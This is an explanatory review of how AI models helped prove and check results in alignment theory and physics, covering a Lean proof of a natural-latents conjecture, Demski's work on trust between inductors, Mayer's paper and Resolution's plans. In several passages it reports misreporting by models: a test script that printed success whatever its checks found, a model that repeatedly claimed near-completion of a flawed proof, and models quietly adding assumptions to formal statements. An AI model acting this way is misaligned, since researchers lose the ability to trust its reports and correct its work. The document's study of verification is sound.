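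This is a sound proof of the resampling lemma with a different definition of error, but Lorell wasn't sure the new definition was acceptable. KL divergence has a clear meaning in this setting, because it measures how much worse a mind predicts the world when it uses the wrong distribution. Jensen-Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc to him, and he wanted a better reason for using it than that it made the proof work.

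A reader asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code to search for counterexamples to the new lemma, and the code found none. The reader hadn't looked at the code and advised others not to rely on it. This caution was justified, because the first script tested four distributions and then printed that all the examples verified the theorem. It would have printed this even if its checks had failed. Lorell's own tests, which included a search that tried to break the bound, are better evidence. The proof is better still, because it is short enough to check.

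### A proof that nobody had to read

By January 2026 no one had settled the original conjecture. Gillen and Harwood had nearly proved it for the special case in which X and Y each have two equally likely values. For the general case, their best approach was to compare three simple candidates for Γ that always exist. A constant Γ has total error I(X;Y), a copy of X has H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has H(Y|X). They hoped to show that if all three errors are large, then V's errors must be large too.

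A commenter showed with a small example that the simple candidates can all fail. X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, but each of the simple candidates has an error of k bits. The authors agreed. They had also said that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

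The proof took seven months. Lorell spent about a month of that time trying out ways of using frontier models to translate mathematics into Lean and search for proofs there. On 11 August 2026 he announced a complete Lean proof of the conjecture with C = 1771. The old constant was 9, but it applied to the largest of the errors, while the new one applies to their sum. That difference can account for a factor of three at most.

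Other people had been trying the same thing. One researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background of other work. Fable claimed a similar result, also with a large constant, but the researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. For a week, Fable found and repaired flaws dozens of times and kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. The researcher could no longer tell how much of the argument was real and gave up. Another person had been using spare tokens on the problem each week, without success.

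There were at least two failed attempts alongside the successful one, and probably others that nobody mentioned. Lorell may have succeeded because of his methods, the models he used, his knowledge of the problem or luck. The researcher who gave up was right to insist on Lean, because a long informal proof that a model has patched dozens of times gives a reader very little reason to believe the result, though a Lean proof that never quite gets finished is no better.

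Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose, and joked about how unpresentable it was. When a reader asked why the problem had been so hard, he said he had no idea and hadn't gone over the proof's details very carefully. The correct proof came with no explanation at first, whereas the false proof of 2025 had come with one that people found illuminating. Opinions of the result's importance had also changed. One person who used a lot of tokens on it in 2026 didn't think it mattered much to the wider research programme, compared with other open questions.

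### Doubts about what Lean had proved

Readers of Lorell's announcement soon began discussing whether the models had proved the right thing. One reader used two AI models to look for exploits in the Lean code and check that it matched the theorem, and neither review reported a problem. Someone replied that this was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the models that wrote the proof were in a state that led them to cheat and hide it, reading their text might put the reviewing models in the same state, even without any coordination. Another reader thought the models might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, and had seen this happen even with fairly simple proofs.

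Another researcher settled the matter with an independent Lean statement of the conjecture, which they had written by hand, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. They wrote a little code to connect Lorell's proof to it, then ran the combined proof through Comparator with their own version as the trusted statement. The proof passed, and the researcher said they no longer had to trust any AI output.

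The connecting code could not introduce an undetected error, because Lean checks it like the rest of the proof. If a model had added an assumption to Lorell's version without reporting it, to make the theorem easier to prove, the proof would not have connected to a statement without that assumption. This researcher had seen models add assumptions in this way. The remaining risks are that the handwritten statement is wrong or that the checking software has a bug. Someone else also read Lorell's main statements and definitions and thought they were right.

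This would be harder to arrange for most results in alignment theory. The conjecture had been public for 16 months, and its terms are standard quantities from information theory, so two people could translate it separately and expect their versions to match. When a theorist has only just invented a definition, usually nobody else has written it down.

### Bringing down the constant

A constant of 1771 is enough to show that the deterministic errors go to zero when the stochastic ones do, but the bound is weak in practice. If V's errors add up to 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 17.71 bits. But if X and Y are yes-or-no variables, a trivial Γ that never changes already has an error of at most 1 bit.

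Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698, and a later proof reduced it to 96. The person who posted that proof was optimistic about reaching single digits soon.

| Constant C | Guaranteed total error of Γ when V's errors total 0.01 bits |
|---|---|
| 1771 | 17.71 bits |
| 698 | 6.98 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits |

For yes-or-no variables, only the last row improves on the obvious bound, and the improvement is slight. Lorell hoped to reduce the constant to about 2 to 5. With a constant of 5, the guarantee would be 0.05 bits, and the theorem would start to be useful for errors that someone might measure in practice.

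Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the proof of the 698 bound from a clean copy of the code and confirmed that Lean accepted it. It also noticed that the new file proved 698 only for an intermediate quantity. The main theorems that other people would use still had 1771 in them, so at that point the published theorem did not match the headline number.

Lorell wanted a small constant mainly because he expected its proof to be more informative. If the best possible constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on a mechanism that has little to do with the problem. A proof that gets close to the best value has to use whatever makes the theorem true.

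The researchers' guess for that value was too low. Gillen and Harwood had searched numerically for the distribution with the worst ratio between deterministic and stochastic errors, and found nothing above about 1.82. Lorell kept getting 1.838 in his own tests and suggested that the true constant was around there. A reader doubted this and soon posted a Lean proof that the constant is at least 1.948.

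A search for the worst case can only show that the constant is at least as large as the worst ratio it finds. Two similar answers were understandably persuasive, but both searches could have missed worse cases. Gillen and Harwood had looked mainly at variables with two or three values, and they warned that their program got stuck more often as the number of values grew. Lorell's figure may have had the same limitation. The searches did give the right answer to the more important question of whether the conjecture was true at all.

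### A stronger version that is false

One reader was dissatisfied with the theorem because it limits only the sum of the errors, so Γ can leave more of the dependence between X and Y unexplained than V does. The reader wanted a Γ whose mediation error is no larger than V's, and whose redundancy errors add up to at most a constant times V's. Another participant, who said the discussion was above their head, posted a reply from Claude Opus 5 that gave a counterexample.

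Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. A third party makes V by showing X with probability λ = 0.1 and a blank otherwise. The entropy of an event with probability 0.1 is 0.469 bits, so H(X|Y) = 0.469 and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

When V is blank, which happens nine times in ten, it accounts for none of the information X and Y share, so the error I(X;Y|V) is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478. One time in ten V reveals X, so the error I(V;X|Y) is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.0469. Given X, Y provides no information about V, so the error I(V;Y|X) is 0.

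The next step is to find a deterministic Γ with a mediation error of at most 0.478. A constant Γ has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is 0.531, slightly above the limit. Any other Γ must give different labels to some of the four possible pairs (X,Y). These pairs can be arranged in a ring, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours always share the value of X or of Y. If two neighbours have different labels, the value they share does not determine Γ, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy errors. The label must change at least twice around the ring, because it has to return to its starting value. The redundancy errors therefore add up to at least 0.469 bits, and copying X achieves this minimum.

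The smallest error any allowed deterministic latent can have is 0.469 bits, 10 times V's error of 0.0469 bits. This ratio is always 1/λ, so it would be 100 for λ = 0.01, and no constant bounds it for every λ.

This example doesn't contradict the original theorem, because V's errors total 0.525 bits and those of a copy of X total only 0.469. The problem comes entirely from the strict limit on mediation error. As Claude pointed out, V can use a coin flip to decide whether to reveal X or nothing, but a deterministic latent can't. If the limit were 0.054 bits looser, the constant Γ would be allowed, and its other errors would be zero.

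The reader accepted that the stronger version was false and began working on a weaker one. This is probably the clearest success for a model in the episode. It required very little trust because anyone comfortable with entropies can check the counterexample on paper, though the person who posted it couldn't judge it.

Claude also suggested a strengthening that might still hold, in which the mediation error gets some weight other than 1 in both sums. For any fixed weight, this already follows from Lorell's theorem, with a larger constant. It would be new only if the same constant had to work for all weights, and Claude didn't state that condition.

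### More than two observables

The theorem covers two observed variables, and the obvious next step was to extend it to more. Claude had warned that the methods used for the smaller constants were specific to two variables and might not extend easily. Another researcher, working mainly with GPT-5.6, soon had a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number, but the proof was about the wrong kind of latent. The researcher had read through the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, and only noticed the mistake afterwards, with some embarrassment.

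With several observables, redundancy can be defined in two ways. A strong natural latent can be recovered from any single observable, and a weak one from all the observables together after any one is left out. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. The bias is a weak natural latent but not a strong one, since it can be recovered from any 999 rolls but not from a single roll. The researcher had meant to cover strong latents but had covered weak ones instead.

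The mistake is easy to make when extending a theorem about two variables, because leaving out one of two observables leaves a single observable, so the definitions agree. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid for the statement in the file. The researcher later added a proof for strong latents and every case in between.

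## What have models contributed to other work in alignment theory?

Few other alignment theorists have published an account of what a model did for them and how they checked its work. Abram Demski and Anson Berns have shared unfinished work on trust between logical inductors. Matthias Mayer has published a complete paper on predicting sequences, with its proofs in Lean. A new organisation called Resolution intends to do this kind of work on a much larger scale. So far it has announced plans and funding but no theorems.

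### A debate theorem formalized by hand

In November 2023, Geoffrey Irving told other Lean users that he had formalized a theorem about debate from a paper he had just co-written (Irving 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*). He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a "baby step", and he doesn't mention any help from AI. He formalized the theorem partly for fun and partly to learn how Lean 4 differed from Lean 3, and he thought the basic definitions would be useful if anyone wanted to formalize later results.

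Under the theorem, the judge reaches the right verdict with a probability of at least 3/5, whether the claim under debate is true or false. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked about this figure, Irving explained that any probability above one half would do, because repetition can then make the verdict more reliable. For example, if the errors in different debates are independent, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. Irving also thought his formal statement was "pretty lazy" and needed tidying.

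This is a useful baseline for later work. An expert spent his own time translating an existing proof into Lean, which gave more certainty about a simple theorem. He understood both the theorem and the Lean code, while not everyone who now has a Lean proof understands both.

### When can one reasoner trust another?

Every day, a logical inductor assigns each mathematical sentence a probability, which works like a market price, while a slow process of deduction reveals which sentences are theorems. The defining condition, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, is that no trader who runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit. Suppose a true sentence pays a dollar, and the inductor kept pricing some family of sentences at 30 cents each even though half of them turned out to be true. A trader who could quickly recognise the family could make unlimited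 profit by buying them all, so a logical inductor has to correct its prices.

Demski and Berns use two inductors, one for human progress and one for AI progress, according to *Abram Demski*, Demski's mentor profile for the MATS research programme. Demski sees the question of when one agent can trust another as a basic gap in arguments for AI safety, because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, so past observations of them are a weaker guide.

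The criterion for trust comes from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper by Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues about what it means to defer to an expert. The obvious rule, adopting whatever probabilities the expert gives, fails if the expert is unsure what their own probabilities are. Suppose a forecaster is only 90% sure what her own forecast is. Someone who has just read the forecast knows what it is, but following the rule would make them only 90% sure.

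The philosophers proposed that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They proved that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates. For any quantity and any number t, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate must then be at least t. For example, learning that a weather forecaster expects at least 10 mm of rain should make you expect at least 10 mm. An expert can meet this condition even if they are unsure of their own opinions.

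Demski set out to translate the paper's results to logical inductors, which gave him an abstract criterion for when an inductor is trustworthy. He and Berns then investigated whether specific proposals for building a trustworthy inductor met that criterion. Demski mostly looked for positive results and Berns for negative ones.

### What Demski read and what he left to Claude

The two researchers spoke once a week and sent each other their raw conversations with models, along with model-written summaries. With the raw conversations, each could ask for a new summary of whatever interested him most. According to *what comes with cheap math*, they did most of the work with Claude Opus 4.8 and occasionally asked GPT-5.5 for a second opinion. Demski found that working this way made him focus more on intuitions and less on the mathematics.

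At the time of writing, Demski hadn't read Claude's Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements. He asked models how the formalization had gone and whether it covered the claims in the English version. He focused on understanding the proofs in ordinary mathematical language, as he would with a paper.

He found the gaps between Claude's claims and the Lean code this way. He doesn't describe each gap, but he mentions that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions. For instance, a theorem that the human inductor comes to trust the AI inductor would be worth little if the Lean version assumed something close to trust. He expected that he had missed other gaps.

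The Lean verification here is not strong evidence, because Demski had not compared the formal statements with the claims himself. Reading the statements is usually much quicker than reading the proofs and would make the existing Lean code far more valuable.

Demski can't say confidently that working with the models was faster than doing the research without them. He did feel that Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point, in that he could now keep going and keep making progress. Both can be true because the models produced possible results faster than he could understand them, leaving a backlog he calls a kind of "intellectual debt". After about two months of work, he had spent a couple of weeks going back over the results slowly, and he expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more. He was sure that Claude Fable would have done a better job, but he would still have had to go over the results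 himself.

He and Berns released a folder of conversations, summaries and recorded meetings, with a warning that some of it was probably slop. Demski thought there was a "somewhat good chance" that it contained real results of interest. For now, the project is better evidence of what working with a model is like than of what a model can prove. Even if every result holds up, the setup leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction changes the outcome, and covers only what an AI should be trained to do, not whether the training works.

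### An open question about prediction

Mayer's paper is a much clearer example of a finished result. He works at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and the question came from Vanessa Kosoy. It is part of her search for programs that run quickly, predict a sequence one letter at a time, and make few mistakes if the sequence has a short description. Kosoy is also one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should act when its hypotheses describe the world only partly, but the paper isn't about that theory itself.

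*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) compares two ways of describing a word. A zipline program builds a word by taking letters from shorter words in turn, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. The program can reuse a shorter word many times. An arithmetic repetition system gives some letters outright and copies the rest from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions. It can describe abababab, at any length, in three items: the first letter is a, the second is b, and every letter appears again two places later.

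Kosoy already had a fast predictor that makes few mistakes when the copying description is short. If every short zipline program could be turned into a copying description of nearly the same size, her predictor would also make few mistakes when the zipline program is short. She proved that, for a word of n letters, the copying description is longer than the zipline program by a factor of at most about n^(1/3), and asked whether this was the best possible bound.

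The right exponent is 1/4. For a word of n letters, the smallest copying description is at most 2n^(1/4) times the size of the smallest zipline program, and some words come close to needing a factor of n^(1/4). For a word of a trillion letters, Kosoy's bound allowed a factor of about 45,000, and the new one allows 2,000. The factor still grows too fast for the guarantee for Kosoy's predictor to extend to zipline programs by this route. Whether some other fast predictor would work is still open.

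The proof depends on where the copies of a shorter word fall. Suppose one copy occupies positions 0, 4, 8 and so on, and another occupies 1, 3, 5 and so on. The widely spaced copy has the earlier first letter, but it is behind from the second letter onwards (4 against 3). A letter that is behind can be copied from the other version in one instruction. Letters with no earlier version to copy from take more instructions, but a widely spaced copy can be ahead of a narrower one only near its beginning, for fewer than √n letters.

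The proof of the upper bound handles the earliest letters one at a time, which takes about n^(1/4) for each connection in the zipline program and leaves few demanding stretches further on. The proof of the lower bound constructs a word in which the lead alternates among many copies, and fills those stretches with random bits that no single instruction can copy in bulk.

### How the models found and checked the answer

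Mayer credits the constructions and proofs to AI agents, which he started, stopped and redirected in rounds. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found the first words that force the factor to grow as a power of n, with an exponent of 1/6. It also found the first upper bound with an exponent of 1/4, up to a logarithmic factor. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first words that raise the lower bound's exponent to 1/4, and later found the simpler proofs in the paper. Mayer chose the questions, asked for a better exponent and simpler arguments, and decided which proofs to use.

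The checking was unusually thorough:

- Models from one company reviewed the work of models from the other without seeing earlier reviews, and about one result in ten was due for a further independent audit.
- Codex carried out four full audits of the paper. Three found errors, which the agents corrected and checked again.
- Claude agents formalized every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own argument in Lean. The exceptions are some comparisons that rely on other people's results.
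- Codex compared the Lean statements with the text. Mayer did the same himself for the two main theorems and the corollary that combines them.
- Mayer read the main text in full and the appendices at the level of their arguments. When he checked some arguments in detail, he noticed that a converse was missing.

Three of the four audits found errors, which is a lot for a paper whose rules already required review by a second model, though Mayer doesn't say how serious the errors were. The main theorems are still very likely to be right, because Lean has checked their proofs and a person has checked their statements. For the smaller results, readers depend more on Codex's judgement that the formal statements are faithful.

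Newer models probably explain some of the difference between this project and Demski's, but the question also matters. Kosoy had already defined every term and proved a first bound, so the agents had a specific number to improve and Mayer could recognise an improvement. Demski and Berns were still working out whether their definitions captured trust. Mayer's result is also far from any claim about real AI systems, so it is weak evidence of how well models would do with the more distinctive problems of alignment.

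### Resolution's plan to automate theory

Researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution in 2026. Its leaders include Irving and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution, first called Sequent, set a target in its launch post of 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

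One of Resolution's aims is to prove that a training method, such as debate, makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely once there is enough training and data. The proofs would rest on assumptions about the training process, and it doesn't expect to prove such guarantees for actual neural networks. It would use experiments to bring real training closer to the conditions in the theorems.

Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because proofs can be checked, and models do best at tasks with checkable answers. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a division of labour in which people look for good definitions while models generate conjectures, prove them, find counterexamples and run numerical experiments. He said models were already "very, very good" at all four tasks, but he didn't name a theorem that a model had produced for alignment.

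Irving gave an example of a definition he would like somebody to find. Companies train a model, ask it to generate data, train on that data and repeat, with perhaps thousands of variations on the process. Irving wants a simple mathematical model of this loop that still reproduces some odd effects seen in real systems. One such effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's output, even when that output is only a list of numbers. Researchers could then use the mathematical model to compare training methods.

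Resolution's founders accept that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Automation could still help indirectly. If a model can find a counterexample in an hour, a theorist can discard a bad definition the same day and try another. This only works if a model can detect the definition's failure and somebody recognises that the failure matters.

Resolution therefore plans to rely on experienced researchers' taste and to screen ideas with both proofs and experiments, because a false lead is less likely to survive both. It also wants tools that let a model check its work against another company's model, as Mayer did. It expects the work to resemble programming with AI agents at first, with people and models taking turns to build something large. The Erdős results came instead from a system that ran by itself on a long list of well-defined problems.

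The founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are honestly trying to help. They expect that some mistakes in work that depends on taste will be very hard to catch. When they announced the grant, they wrote that frontier systems could now make nontrivial theoretical progress, but the example in their launch post was the unit distance conjecture, which is pure mathematics. The plan shows what some well-informed people expect from models, and they have staked their careers on it, but it isn't a record of results.

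### How thin the record is

Other parts of alignment theory seem to have no comparable first-hand account. These include singular learning theory, infra-Bayesianism proper, and the study of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The same is true of heuristic arguments, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate what a neural network will do from its internal structure without a full proof. Researchers in these areas may well use models every day, but a reader can't tell which steps the model took, or who checked them, from a line of thanks in a paper or from Levine's footnote that he wrote his survey with AI collaborators.

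One case from game theory comes close. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading its opponent's source code, and it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it also proves S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

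Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of argument in Lean, with an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Lean checks the proofs, but Levine doesn't say in the short summary whether the pipeline uses a language model or a more conventional method of proof search.

Heuristic arguments may be a good place to look for the next results. According to Resolution, research on them has been producing conjectures in complexity theory that people outside alignment might be able to resolve. Such conjectures are already stated precisely, as Kosoy's question was.

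People are also more likely to write about a success than about a month of unsuccessful prompting. The failed attempts on the natural latents theorem in 2026 might never have become public if nobody had announced a proof. With so few cases and no count of the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate for alignment theory itself.

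## How can a proposed link between two formalisms be plausible and wrong?

A theorist can save months of work by showing that a problem in one formalism is the same as one already solved in another. Language models are trained on text about more formalisms than any one person could study, so they are an obvious source of such links. But a suggested link often amounts to "this is really just that", which isn't precise enough to prove or refute.

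### What a sound link needs

Logarithms are a link that works. Before calculators, people multiplied two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding those, and finding the number whose logarithm was the sum. The link has a map from each number to its logarithm, a hypothesis that the numbers are positive, and a proof that the map preserves the relationship people want to use, log(ab) = log a + log b. The proof covers only multiplication. Since log(a + b) doesn't generally equal log a + log b, the same tables don't help with adding numbers.

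A link between two formalisms in alignment theory needs the same parts: a map between their objects, hypotheses that hold in both formalisms, and a proof that the map preserves the property of interest.

Two formalisms sometimes use the same word for different things, which can make a false link between them seem plausible. A gas in a sealed box settles into equilibrium by itself. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing alone, and players may never reach one. The behavior of the gas is therefore no reason to expect two AI debaters to settle into equilibrium.

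A theorem can also rely on an assumption that only one of the two formalisms satisfies. AISI notes that if a guarantee about supervising AI describes a game's equilibrium, it holds only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium. A logical inductor's probabilities obey the laws of probability only in the limit, so Demski can't simply apply theorems about deference between ideal reasoners to logical inductors.

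A result that holds when two things are exactly equal often fails when they are only nearly equal. For example, functions that are equal everywhere have equal slopes, but sin(1000x)/100 is never more than 0.01 away from zero and its slope still reaches 10. The false proof about natural latents contains an error of this kind, because it uses an approximation for KL divergence outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

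People and models also reverse implications. Anyone who maximises expected utility has transitive preferences, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. But an AI system can have transitive preferences without maximising expected utility, for example by always picking the gamble with the best worst case.

A correspondence can be rigorous and still too weak to transfer any useful theorem. For example, mathematicians can pair the whole numbers with the fractions so that each has exactly one partner. But the pairing doesn't preserve order, so the fact that every whole number has a next one doesn't carry over to the fractions, since there is another fraction between any two.

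### A constructed example: two theories of free energy

The following argument is a constructed example, not a record of something a model wrote. A researcher asks whether singular learning theory has any implications for how agents behave, and a model replies:

*Singular learning theory ranks solutions by free energy, which favours simple ones. Active inference describes agents that minimise free energy, and the two free energies are the same quantity. These agents choose their actions by minimising expected free energy. They therefore prefer simple models.*

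In singular learning theory, free energy is −ln p(data), where p(data), known as the evidence, is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. For n data points, the free energy of one region of settings is roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is the learning coefficient, which is smaller for simpler solutions.

Suppose one solution has λ = 5, and another has λ = 10 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. With 10,000 data points, the simpler solution is about 46 lower on the second term and 10 higher on the first, so it has the lower free energy. With 100,000 data points, it is about 58 lower and 100 higher, so the more accurate solution has the lower free energy. The theory therefore favours the simpler solution only until there is enough data for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in λ.

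Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which organisms perceive and act by minimising free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the quantities involved. An agent observes o and forms beliefs Q about a hidden state x. Its variational free energy is the average over Q of ln Q(x) − ln p(o,x), which can be rewritten as

F = −ln p(o) + D(Q‖p(x|o)).

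The KL divergence D is never negative, and it is zero when Q is the exact posterior given the observation. The minimum of F is therefore −ln p(o), the negative log evidence. If the hidden state is the parameters of a statistical model and the observation is the whole data set, this is the free energy of singular learning theory. The language model's first step is correct, provided the agent can hold any beliefs. An agent limited to simple approximations may not reach the minimum.

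The next step fails because expected free energy is a different quantity. Variational free energy scores beliefs about data the agent already has, whereas expected free energy scores a plan, π, by what the agent expects to observe if it carries the plan out. Under the usual approximations it is

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x|o)‖Q(x|π))],

where E is an average over those future observations and p̃ describes what the agent wants to see. The last term is the information the agent expects to gain. It has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G looks for observations that will change its beliefs.

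For example, suppose an agent can watch one of two lamps. The first shows red if a hidden coin landed heads and green if it landed tails, and the second shows red or green at random. The agent doesn't mind which colour it sees, so the first term is 1 bit for either lamp. The agent gains 1 bit of information from watching the first lamp and none from watching the second, so their expected free energies are 0 bits and 1 bit. The agent watches the first lamp because it is informative, which has nothing to do with whether a model is simple.

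For the argument to work, the sign would have to be the opposite. Variational free energy can also be written as a penalty for explaining the data badly plus a penalty, D(Q‖p(x)), for moving beliefs away from the prior. In singular learning theory, the λ ln n term that favours simple solutions comes almost entirely from this second penalty. Expected free energy has a very similar term, but with a negative sign, so minimising it favours larger changes in belief.

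A model could easily pick up the mistake from the active inference literature, which often presents expected free energy as a straightforward extension of variational free energy. Millidge and colleagues derived what they consider the natural extension and showed that expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain. They also proposed a replacement for expected free energy that does reduce to variational free energy once the observations are known. Using it would repair the mathematical connection but not the model's argument, because the replacement also rewards information gain.

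Even if the two quantities were equal, the formula nL + λ ln n might not hold for an agent. It assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed source, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. AISI lists extending theories of training to this situation as an open question.

The error is harder to notice because the conclusion is partly true. These agents use variational free energy to interpret what they have already seen, so they may well favour simpler explanations of it. Someone who tested the claim on a perception task could find that it held and wrongly take this as support for the claim about actions.

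### A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, gives an example in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. He says that when he was testing models' understanding of a paper he wrote in 2014, GPT-5 summarised it perfectly and then suggested a new way to study the same problem, including the central equations. Hsu developed the idea by having some models generate steps and others check them. *Physics Letters B* accepted the result after peer review, and he thought it might be the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI.

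The question was whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without contradicting relativity. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system's state changes, doesn't depend on the state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed versions in which it does.

GPT-5's suggestion connects this question to the way physicists divide spacetime into moments. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so predictions shouldn't depend on how anyone slices spacetime. In the Tomonaga-Schwinger formulation of quantum field theory, one can push a slice forward at a single place. If x and y are too far apart for light to travel between them, pushing at x and then y must give the same state as pushing at y and then x. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, worked out what this requires if the Hamiltonian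 at each point has an ordinary part H and a state-dependent part N:

[H(x) + N_x, H(y) + N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0.

Here [A, B] means AB − BA, and δ_yN_x is how much N at x changes when someone pushes the slice at y.

In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that this condition tests whether a theory's Hamiltonian is local, not whether the theory is nonlinear. A Hamiltonian is local if the part at each point involves only that point.

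| Hamiltonian | Nonlinear? | Local? | Hsu's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard field theory | No | Yes | Passes |
| Linear, but joins distant points | No | No | Fails |
| Weinberg's type | Yes | Yes | Passes, if distant operators commute |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's type | Yes | No | Fails |

Weinberg's theory is a known bad case because, as Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed around 1990, theories like it allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins are always opposite, and the extra term in Bob's Hamiltonian is proportional to his particle's average spin. The average is zero at first, so the term is too. If Alice measures her particle and finds spin up, Bob's is now spin down and the term is no longer zero. Her measurement immediately changes the law for Bob's particle, however far away he is.

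Hsu's paper partly anticipated the problem. It acknowledges that Weinberg's theory passes if operators at distant points commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but argues that nonlinear evolution destroys this property. The usual proof that operators keep commuting assumes that the same unitary operator evolves every state, which isn't true in a nonlinear theory. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, notes that the failure of this proof shows only that the property *need not* survive, not that it doesn't.

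The equivalence of the Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures seems to survive in this case. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on “Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics”*, argues that the evolution is still unitary for a fixed starting state, so it preserves the relations between operators. He later gave a more general proof in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), for Hamiltonians that depend on the state through average values.

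Hsu replied in a comment on Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He pointed to the model in the table's last row, which David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed to avoid faster-than-light influences. The model fails Hsu's condition, so perhaps the condition was more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu also argued that physicists were still proposing nonlinear theories, and that the question deserved a closer look using field theory. Kajuri likewise thought the finding about Kaplan and Rajendran's model was potentially the paper's most important result, and said he would have been quite impressed if a graduate student had come up with the central idea.

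Kajuri raised a different doubt about the equation the analysis starts from. In the 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that evolving even a simple quantum field between arbitrary slices generally doesn't work as the equation assumes. Hsu answered that their result concerns slices a finite distance apart, while his condition concerns infinitesimal changes.

By November 2026, the main technical point had gone against Hsu. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, write that Oppenheim and Diósi had rebutted his analysis, and that a local Hamiltonian is what matters for the condition. They apply a version of the condition to their own nonlinear theory of gravity, and the theory satisfies it, so the condition is useful, though not in the way Hsu's title suggests. They also treat the Tomonaga-Schwinger equation as a simplifying assumption that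 may not be appropriate in general.

The critics still disagree about whether Weinberg's theory violates relativity's symmetry between observers. Oppenheim thinks it does, while Diósi thinks the theory violates only causality. In Gisin's argument, signalling requires entanglement, a nonlinear law and a measurement that collapses the state. Hsu's equation describes how states evolve between measurements, so it doesn't include the collapse.

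None of this required an error in the algebra. GPT-5 had found a real condition and a real connection to relativity, but satisfying the condition doesn't make a theory compatible with what physicists usually want from relativity. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none identified the flaw until he prompted them explicitly. Those models, now a year old, were among the best available at the time.

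### A link that held

Five months later, another OpenAI model correctly connected two distant fields. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had disproved this with arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

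The improvement is small, but it doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of points grows, as Erdős's conjecture says it must. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin put it at roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is still much higher, so nobody knows the true maximum.

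The model brought algebraic number theory into a problem about geometry. The connection wasn't entirely new, because number theory already explains why a square grid is a good arrangement. Each point far from the grid's edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, such as the point 3 steps across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances. The point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi. In these numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Other primes that factor this way give more directions for a step of length 1.

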